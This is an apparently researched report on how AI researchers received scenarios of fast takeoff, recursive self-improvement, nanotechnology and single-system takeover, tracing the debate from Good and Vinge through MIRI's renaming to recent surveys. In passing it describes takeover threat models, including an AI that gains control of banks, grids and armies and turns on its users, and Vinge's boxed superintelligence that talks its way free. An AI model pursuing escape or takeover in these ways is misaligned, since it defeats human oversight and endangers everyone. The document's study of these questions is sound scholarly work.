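# How machine learning researchers received scenarios of fast takeoff, recursive self-improvement and nanotechnology

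## The classic scenario and its separable parts

Since the 1960s, people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would happen if machines became better than humans at designing machines. By the 2000s, one answer, which this report calls the classic scenario, had become common among those who feared the result. In this scenario, a small team builds a program that repeatedly improves its own design. Within days or months, the program far exceeds human ability at everything. It then invents some decisive technology, often molecular nanotechnology (proposed machinery that would build objects, including copies of itself, by placing molecules precisely), and overpowers everyone else, including other AI systems. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, names Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, as the chief advocate of such stories,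 and describes the modest hardware they assumed as a "brain in a box in a basement".

Many machine learning researchers, whose field produces most of today's AI, called the classic scenario science fiction. People worried about AI still argue over whether leading with it hurt their credibility with these researchers, and whether gradual stories, closer to how present-day AI works, were more persuasive. As of late 2026, governments and frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) openly debate automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, but stories about nanotechnology play no part in that debate. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards automated AI research.

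### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the classic scenario comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This feedback loop, in which an AI system improves itself or designs its successor, is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

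Good opened the essay's abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he did not intend the essay as a warning. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". But he had also seen the danger, and in a 1959 report he described possible outcomes of an explosion ranging from utopia to the extermination of the human race.

The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out in steps, so that a critic would have to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

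- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. Chalmers let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades, so this version allows a much slower timeline than the classic scenario does.

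Good's reasoning supports the amplification premise only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers named the proportionality thesis. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the hundredth generation is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the original designer. Chalmers also considered diminishing returns, where a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence then levels off at about 21 percent above the starting point. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is compatible with either outcome.

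### Four claims in one story

Even if Good was right, his argument doesn't determine how long the intelligence explosion would take, what the machines would invent or who would end up in control. The classic scenario therefore combines four claims: a self-improvement loop, a fast takeoff, a decisive technology and a single winner. Someone can accept any one of them without accepting the rest.

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made molecular nanotechnology famous, accepts the self-improvement loop but rejects the single self-improving machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the observation that AI can automate the tasks of AI research. Better tools then speed up the making of better tools, across many separate systems. A translation program does not need to be able to redesign itself, because developers with AI assistance can replace it with a better one. Drexler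 expected this process to reach superintelligent levels and thought it might be very fast, but saw little reason for anyone to build an agent that rewrites itself.

A person can also accept that AI will help build AI but doubt that an explosion will follow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society compared several models of automated AI research. In the explosive model, AI systems take over a growing share of the work until research runs a thousand times as fast as humans could manage alone. In another model, the slowest part of the process limits the whole, as in Amdahl's law from computer science. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, research can never go more than five times as fast, no matter how quickly machines do the rest.

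How fast takeoff happens is a separate claim. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in hours to months. In a gradual takeoff this takes years, and people use visibly intermediate systems along the way. Older texts often call this a "slow takeoff". The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that writers on takeoff use "slow" to mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well be the faster one in calendar time. The researcher Tom Davidson combines the self-improvement loop with a gradual takeoff. In his model, as the blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes it, early coding systems speed up AI research a little, later systems speed it up more, and systems near human level do the vast majority of the work, so progress accelerates throughout without an overnight jump.

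There is also an argument for the opposite combination, a fast takeoff without recursive self-improvement. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky about chimpanzees, which share 95 percent of human DNA. Human intelligence was a sharp break with everything before it, although no ape redesigned its own brain. For Yudkowsky this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a machine might become far more powerful once someone adds the last missing part. Yudkowsky also believed in recursive self-improvement and thought it was the biggest factor, but someone who considered it impossible could still accept his point about chimpanzees.

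Fast takeoff is a stronger claim than ordinary rapid progress. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book brought the classic scenario to a wide public, used a model in which the growth rate itself rises as intelligence rises. In that model, the first doubling takes 7.5 months and the thousandfold gain comes within 17.9 months. The curve goes to infinity at 18 months, though physical limits would intervene before then.

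A decisive technology does not require recursive self-improvement or a takeoff of any speed. Human scientists built the atomic bomb, and the United States was the only country to have it for four years, though it did not come to rule the world. Someone might likewise believe that human engineers will one day build molecular nanotechnology, perhaps from diamondoid, and expect nothing dramatic from AI. Nanotechnology advocates use "diamondoid" to mean any very stiff covalently bonded material, while chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

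Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether an AI system able to automate AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Some found this self-evident. Others thought that it would fall far short in fields such as materials science or manufacturing unless developers first made costly efforts to gather data there. They disagreed partly about trial and error. In many fields even the best experts cannot think their way to an answer, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Simulation and automated laboratories might remove the delay this causes in some fields, but nobody yet knows how many. Chalmers had already identified the underlying problem that the capacity to create weapons or take over the world probably does not amplify itself, so it would grow explosively only if it rose together with some capacity that does.

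The last claim is the single winner, or single-system takeover, in which one AI system gains enough advantage to overpower everyone else, including other AI systems. Even if AI improved slowly over twenty years, human researchers set the pace throughout and nobody invented a new weapon, one company's system might still come to run most of the world's banks, power grids and armies because each customer preferred the market leader. If that system then turned against its users, it could take over without any of the other three claims being true.

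Rivals to the classic scenario keep some of these claims and drop others. The most important rivals are deep-learning-grounded scenarios, which are failure stories whose steps follow from how developers train and deploy neural networks. These scenarios can be fast or slow. A gradual one differs from the classic scenario in both speed and technical detail, so a reader who prefers it may be responding to either difference.

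### Machine learning researchers and their evidence

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The people who study it work at universities and companies. Toner and colleagues divide the work at frontier labs between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running and fix what breaks. Many people do some of both.

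Machine learning researchers settle most of their arguments by experiment. In a typical paper, they change a model or its training, then compare the new version with the old one on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Other researchers review the paper before a conference such as NeurIPS accepts it, and rivals try to beat the score. The field also has a tradition of mathematical proof, but a story about the future, even a carefully reasoned one, provides neither a proof nor a measurement.

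This puts the classic scenario at a disadvantage whether or not it is true. Its defenders argue from premises and analogies, such as the one with chimpanzees, about a system that nobody has built. No one can run the decisive experiment in advance, and an experiment that produced a runaway system would come too late to serve as a warning. A researcher who asks for evidence is applying the field's ordinary standard, but the lack of an experiment is a weak reason to think the claim is false.

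Partial results do not settle much either. Benchmarks give detailed and reproducible measurements, as Toner and colleagues acknowledge, but they do not reproduce real working conditions. The workshop participants who disagreed most could also explain away each other's evidence. When a model struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that the problem would soon disappear.

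### What a poor reception can mean

When a researcher dismisses the classic scenario, the dismissal can express disbelief in the claim, dislike of the presentation or distrust of the speaker.

Thorstad simply does not believe the scenario, partly on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up the steady doubling known as Moore's law only by using far more labour and capital, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Answering this objection requires an argument or evidence that AI research is different, or else a weaker claim, rather than a more sober telling of the story. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics, presents evidence for strong growth in machine learning and also defends a weak version of the hypothesis as easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

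Researchers can object to how a claim is framed, including its examples, vocabulary and emphasis, as well as to the claim itself. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that complained of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" at the expense of other opportunities and challenges, a complaint that someone who thought those outcomes possible could also make. Chalmers guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" might have put off academics in general.

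Distrust of the people making these claims has become easier to find now that they include companies with shares to sell. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, Salvaggio (2026) set the company's statements about AI-written code beside its hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio also remarked that METR, which Anthropic had commissioned to assess its progress, has close ties to the industry it monitors. The article also raises technical objections to RSI, so Salvaggio may well both disbelieve the claim and distrust the people making it.

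Short remarks are harder to classify. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers regarded Bostrom's basic views as implausible, which is a judgement about truth, or as a distraction from nearer concerns, which is mostly a judgement about emphasis. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", which could mean that the fear is unfounded, that it sounds like a novel, or that the people who have it have poor judgement. The difference matters for anyone hoping to make the case better next time, because a new framing might win over a reader who disliked the old one, while a reader who distrusts the speaker may need to hear the same claim from somebody else.

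A favourable reception can be just as mixed, because liking a text, agreeing with it and acting on it are different things. A reader can enjoy reading a scenario and still think it has no chance of coming true. Agreement also comes in degrees. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the leading defender of gradual takeoff, yet *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one third. People also act on claims they only partly accept. Chalmers, for example, wrote a long paper on the intelligence explosion while expecting no human-level AI for at least three decades.

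Reviews and praise are mainly evidence that people liked a scenario, while surveys that ask for probabilities show whether they agreed with it. Evidence that people acted on it comes from what they did afterwards, such as changing their research topic, giving money or signing a public letter, as employees of AI companies did in July 2026. The people who act may also be a different audience from the one that objected. Thorstad credits the idea of an intelligence explosion with helping to move charitable donations from global health towards preventing an AI catastrophe, and donors can do that whatever machine learning researchers think of the scenario.

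## The Singularity Institute and the association with Ray Kurzweil

In the 2000s the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity, was the best-known organisation warning of the classic scenario. Most people who recognised the word "singularity" associated it with the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who was optimistic about the future and relied on a different argument. Some of the institute's supporters came to think that AI researchers dismissed the institute because of its name.

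### What "singularity" meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history. He remarked to a colleague that technology was changing human life ever faster and seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

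Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) objected that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought the essential event was the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, through computers, networks, links between people and machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would then create still more intelligent ones in even less time, and the human era might be over within a month or two, or even a day or two.

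Vinge quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and that locking it up would not help. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. He also described a future in which the runaway never starts, because engineers cannot automate the design of ever more complex chips and hardware stops improving.

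Vinge's paper already contains much of the classic scenario and connects it with fiction. Vinge suggested that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the idea's effect, and he cited one of them, Greg Bear, for a picture of the major changes happening within hours.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's argument for a singularity, which rests on a "law of accelerating returns" under which technological progress is exponential. Kurzweil concludes that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have merged with it and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold. His book *The Singularity Is Near* brought this version of the singularity to a large readership in 2005. Good's argument that an AI able to design AI would start a feedback loop doesn't depend on exponential progress, so a person could accept it while expecting computer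 chips to stop improving next year. It is also possible to accept Kurzweil's trends and expect only that people will have better and better tools, with no runaway machine.

### From building AI to fearing it

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges in its own history that they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. In 2001 Yudkowsky realised that this might be wrong and told the institute's main funder.

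Yudkowsky did not oppose building such a machine. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features that he thought would make an AI benevolent. A month later the institute launched Flare, a programming language intended to help with "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia article, the project lapsed as the staff turned to Friendly AI, and the institute's early money came from futurists and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits). For years afterwards the institute hoped to create a Friendly AI. An AI researcher who came across the institute in that period would have found the same few people warning about recursive self-improvement and planning to start it safely.

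From 2006 to 2012 the institute also organised the annual Singularity Summit, which had talks on AI, brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine. Kurzweil helped to found the Summit and sat on the institute's board for a few years, so outsiders had some reason to connect him with Yudkowsky. In 2008 he also co-founded Singularity University, which Fortune (2017) describes as an institute focused on world-changing technologies. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

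By June 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, the word covered much more than AI. *Singular Simplicity*, an article in the report by the philosopher Nordmann (2008), listed conscious superintelligent organisms, nanorobots in the bloodstream and direct communication between minds as parts of a single story. The magazine's subheading called that story "simple--and wrong".

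### What established researchers said

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of prominent researchers on AI's long-term future. Its members included Tom Dietterich, Margaret Boden and Oren Etzioni, who made his remark about a "Frankenstein complex" some years later. They talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The panel's chairs liked the symbolism but thought the two situations very different, because the biologists had faced a sudden and powerful new technique, while AI scientists openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

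Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was equally sceptical about a "coming singularity" and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian outlook, and linked the opposite fear, that machines will escape control, to popular novels and films. Yudkowsky fits neither description, because he both expected and feared an intelligence explosion, and had reached that view by argument.

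This passage is the best evidence that researchers objected to more than the label. The panellists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and Horvitz and Selman defined it much as Good had and listed it separately from the singularity. The panel therefore doubted the feedback loop itself, and had not merely mistaken it for Kurzweil's curves. It is harder to tell how strongly the panel doubted it, because the interim report contains no vote and no technical argument against the loop.

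The panel's advice was also less dismissive than its verdict. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to learn how likely one was. More members supported work on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". But the group that discussed these questions wanted scientists to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

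Yann LeCun was much ruder, at least about Kurzweil. LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, is a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in Carr's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he described Kurzweil as a futurist who sells a lot of books and said that, to his knowledge, Kurzweil had contributed nothing to the science of AI. LeCun also pointed out that the first part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, looks a lot like an exponential, so growth that seems exponential today will very probably hit a limit and flatten out.

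LeCun had a professional reason to be annoyed, because overpromising had led to several AI "winters", periods of lost confidence and funding. He said that hype came from dishonest or self-deluded people and made life harder for serious scientists. His interviewer, Lee Gomes, had noticed that researchers were extremely dismissive of the singularity in private but more temperate in public. If Gomes was right, their published statements understate how dismissive they were.

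Still, LeCun was talking about Kurzweil and the singularity movement, and the Singularity Institute had changed its name two years earlier. His point about sigmoids works best against forecasts that extend a trend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a later essay, calls the same point annoying but technically true, since nothing can grow forever. That doesn't settle whether the curve flattens below human ability or far above it. When Piatetsky (2014) asked LeCun in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* whether AI would reach Kurzweil's singularity, LeCun replied that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time".

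### The change of name

By September 2012, people close to the institute were discussing a new name. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a post on the institute's community blog, LessWrong, describes a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. A friend of the post's author in Britain avoided the word when talking about AI risk, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". A commenter reported that "a prestigious academic type" had rejected the institute out of hand because of its name.

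Other commenters doubted that the name mattered so much. One asked whether a closer look would have won that academic over, since many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. Another thought the name was useful because it attracted people who liked Kurzweil's ideas, some of whom were clever and comfortable with strange arguments. The Summit also brought in much of the institute's revenue. Someone else objected to making an expensive and risky change based on anecdotes.

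The institute changed its name in January 2013. In its official explanation, MIRI (2013) wrote that Singularity University had bought the Summit the month before, and that the institute had agreed as part of the deal to take a new name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. In the staff's market research, researchers also said that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that an organisation's aims can change. These are reasons for choosing a bland name, as universities do, and they would count equally against "Center for AI Safety", a popular suggestion on LessWrong.

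The announcement does not mention Kurzweil or suggest that the old name had done any harm. The omission proves little, because the staff had just sold their conference to a university that Kurzweil co-founded and had good reason to be tactful. They said the new name suited their move towards technical research, which MIRI described as a shift away from "movement-building" when its new website opened.

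### The open letter of January 2015

Two years later, leading AI researchers signed a public statement alongside Yudkowsky. The occasion was a conference held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to bring AI builders from universities and industry together with experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers barred journalists and forbade anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission.

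Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015) reported that Elon Musk discussed the intelligence explosion on stage. But the open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), contains no story about a machine taking over. Its signers agreed that AI research was progressing steadily, that the potential benefits were huge, and that it was important to learn how to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They called for research in fields including economics, law, computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification).

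More than 70 people had signed the letter by January 11, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Peter Norvig of Google, and all three founders of DeepMind. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who had led the Singularity Institute through its renaming, also signed. When AI Magazine printed the letter at the end of the year, it had nearly 7,000 signers, many of them Fellows of the AAAI (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015).

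At least four members of the sceptical AAAI panel signed the 2015 letter: Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Boden. They could do so while still thinking an intelligence explosion as unlikely as the panel had in 2009. Horvitz and Selman had already reported support that year for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and the letter asked for research of that kind. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), a longer document that accompanied the letter, includes the intelligence explosion among possible subjects of study and cites the AAAI panel.

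### Was the name a liability?

The evidence from the time supports a modest version of the claim, that the institute's name led some people to dismiss it without a hearing. Horgan admitted his mistake in print, and the LessWrong stories, though second-hand and anonymous, describe the same mistake. Supporters also complained that academics could not tell the institute from Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for a two-month course. After the renaming, one staff member said that almost every journalist had confused the two.

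Later accounts make stronger claims, but they are weaker evidence about the name. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that people credit Muehlhauser with turning the organisation around between 2011 and 2015 and improving its professionalism and its reputation among donors. The new name is only one of the changes it lists from those years. Yudkowsky has recalled that, before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, some opinions about AI earned people contemptuous looks and lower status. The stigma he describes was attached to opinions, so a new name would not have removed it.

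The warmer reception of 2015 cannot settle the matter, because so much else had changed since the AAAI panel met:

- Deep learning had begun to work. In 2012 a neural network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and by early 2014 Google had bought DeepMind and Facebook had hired LeCun. Researchers who had been disappointed by their field's progress in 2009 now had reason to think about where it was going.
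- The concern had more prominent advocates. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke about it publicly, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.
- There was money for research. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme, as Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, announced.
- MIRI had given up its conference and put its effort into technical work, while newer organisations with no history of using the word "singularity" took over much of the public role.
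- The request was easier to grant. The letter asked researchers to agree that certain work was worth doing, whereas the institute had wanted them to believe that an intelligence explosion was a serious possibility.

Nobody surveyed the same researchers before and after the renaming. An experiment could have tested whether AI researchers objected to the word or to the claim by giving them the institute's summary with "singularity" in some copies and "intelligence explosion" in the others. MIRI's market research might have come close to this, but the announcement gives only its conclusions. The closest available evidence is the AAAI panel, whose members rejected both terms.

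### The word since 2015

The Singularity Institute had dropped the word "singularity" partly to put researchers at ease, but Kurzweil kept using it and called his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. More surprisingly, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started, but he described a change that people live through step by step, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's day or two.

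The singularity is still associated with science fiction. In September 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith introduced a guest article by Ramez Naam, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), by explaining that many AI researchers and entrepreneurs expect a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" leading to a technological singularity. Smith called the singularity a staple of science fiction and mentioned Vinge's novels. Naam, who also writes science fiction, began his argument with a question about measurement. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

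## Published critiques of the intelligence explosion

The 2009 AAAI panel doubted the intelligence explosion but published no technical argument against it. Between 2015 and 2017, four well-known researchers in machine learning and robotics publicly explained their doubts. Andrew Ng thought the danger was too distant to work on, and Rodney Brooks thought superintelligence would not arrive suddenly. Toby Walsh and François Chollet went further and questioned whether self-improvement would ever become a runaway process.

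### Ng, Brooks and Walsh

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous of these objections at a conference in March 2015. He said that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is about priorities. It allows that the problem may arise one day and gives no reason to think that a self-improvement loop would fail. Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

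Brooks, who had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* in 2017. One sin is to assume that a machine that does one task well has all the abilities of a person who can do that task. Another is to extend an exponential curve after its cause has gone. The storage of a $400 iPod grew from 10 to 160 gigabytes between 2002 and 2007, then nearly stopped growing because customers already had room for all their music. Brooks also complained of "Hollywood scenarios", in which one astonishing machine appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He expected many less intelligent and less hostile machines to come before any malicious superintelligence, giving people time to adapt. Someone who expected recursive self-improvement to take several decades could accept this objection to fast takeoff.

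Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, focused on recursive self-improvement in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (AI Magazine, 2017). He distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at doing tasks. An image recognition program, for example, improves with practice, but its method of learning stays the same. Walsh also argued that speed is different from intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He suggested that self-improvement might bring diminishing returns, a possibility Chalmers had already put into numbers, and that intelligence might have a limit comparable to the limits in physics. Walsh offered these as reasons why a singularity might not happen and did not claim to have proved it impossible.

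### Chollet on situation and civilisation

Chollet was an engineer at Google and the creator of Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. His essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* appeared in November 2017, at first with "impossibility" in its title. Yudkowsky answered the following month in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay passage by passage. He argued only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one would happen.

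The essay argued against the "seed AI" that the Singularity Institute had once planned. Such a program was supposed to have general problem-solving ability, which Chollet said does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which establishes that no method beats random chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. He argued that intelligence always fits a particular situation. A Go program is specialized for playing Go, an octopus's brain is specialized for living as an octopus, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might die within a few days. He added that children who grow up without human contact never acquire language. He concluded that improving a brain without changing its body, upbringing and surroundings would achieve little, much as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output.

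Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds without patterns, whereas the real world is full of them. He gave the example of predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73 percent chance predicts well for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), does almost as well with that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and also does well with coins that have any other bias. A human can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which the rule cannot do. He concluded that some methods are more general than others in any world with regularities, and that humans, who have walked on the Moon, are more general than octopuses.

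This answer disposes of the theorem, but it doesn't show how much experience a general learner would need to do science. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had just taught itself Go from the rules alone and, in three days, become far stronger than any human. It hadn't needed the knowledge people had built up over centuries of play. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can quickly play millions of games against itself and the rules always determine who won. To find out whether a new way of training a large neural network works, an AI system usually has to train one. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might be able to draw a sharp distinction between Go and general reasoning, but said that nobody had yet done so.

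Chollet also argued that if problem-solving power came mainly from the brain, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else found impossible, and perhaps take over the world. Instead, most live fairly ordinary lives. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly the same size and design. He argued that comparing people therefore reveals little about what a brain a hundred times larger could do, just as a chimpanzee who studied only other chimpanzees would have no reason to expect rockets.

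The essay's next premise is that no human being has ever designed something more intelligent than a human being. If people eventually do, Chollet wrote, it will be the work of billions of brains over thousands of years, with the help of books, mathematics and computers. He argued that a superhuman AI would be in the same position as a single person, unable to design something more intelligent than itself. It would contribute to the work, and civilisation as a whole would go on improving AI as before.

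According to Yudkowsky, Chollet's argument assumes that no single agent can go much further on a problem than civilisation already has, which chess and Go programs had shown to be false. He also cited Garry Kasparov's 1999 game against thousands of people who chose their moves together over the internet. Kasparov won, which suggests that people do not combine their intelligence very efficiently. Both examples are again games. But even if Chollet was right about single agents, his premise would not rule out the possibility that thousands of AI systems could join the existing research effort and speed up civilisation's own self-improvement loop, as Drexler later argued.

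### Chollet on friction

Chollet argued that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Better factory robots help to build better factory robots, an empire's conquests pay for more conquests, and wealth can earn more wealth. In each case, he argued, growth is linear or S-shaped because another part of the system becomes the bottleneck, returns diminish or opponents react.

He considered science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Science produces knowledge and tools that help scientists make further discoveries, and it has had more and more people and money. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920, and that most measures of medical progress had risen in a straight line for decades. He attributed this to longer training as knowledge accumulates, narrower specialisation,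 and the difficulty of coordinating larger groups.

Yudkowsky thought the growth of the world economy was enough to refute the claim that feedback loops never produce exponential growth. He agreed that science had not sped up lately, but blamed human institutions and human brains, each of which has to learn everything from birth, whereas an AI can be copied with its knowledge intact. He also objected that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, so the harmlessness of compound interest in a savings account is no evidence that a chain reaction in uranium is safe.

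The two men were partly talking about different measurements. Economists can count output in dollars, but progress in physics has no agreed unit, so whether the last century's discoveries form a straight line depends on how much importance one gives to each. The number of scientists and the amount of capital also grew throughout both examples, so neither shows what a loop would do without outside help.

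Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed more specifically about whether human brains limit the pace of AI research. Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold. Both numbers were guesses, but the question is factual, and by 2026 researchers were trying to answer it with measurements.

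### How typical the critics were

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed authors of machine learning papers about an argument close to Good's. Grace and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report on the 2016 round, in which 352 people who had published at two leading conferences took part. The survey asked them to suppose that AI systems do nearly all research and development. Some people argue that technological progress could then become more than ten times faster in less than five years, because better AI would speed up AI research as well. Asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct, the respondents divided as follows:

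| Answer in 2016 | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half the respondents therefore leaned the same way as Walsh and Chollet. The other half, a year before Chollet's essay, gave the argument at least an even chance, so a word like "impossible" would have misrepresented the field. The 2022 round produced much the same division. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. ChatGPT appeared between these two rounds but apparently changed few minds on this question.

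The question was much milder than the classic scenario. It allowed five years instead of days, and did not involve one system taking over. The 2016 respondents were more sceptical of something closer to a fast takeoff. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of matching them. Only about a fifth of the people invited in 2016 took part, and a smaller share did in 2023, so the surveys may overrepresent researchers interested in the subject. They are still a better guide to the profession's views than a handful of essays by its most outspoken members.

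### A model of the loop

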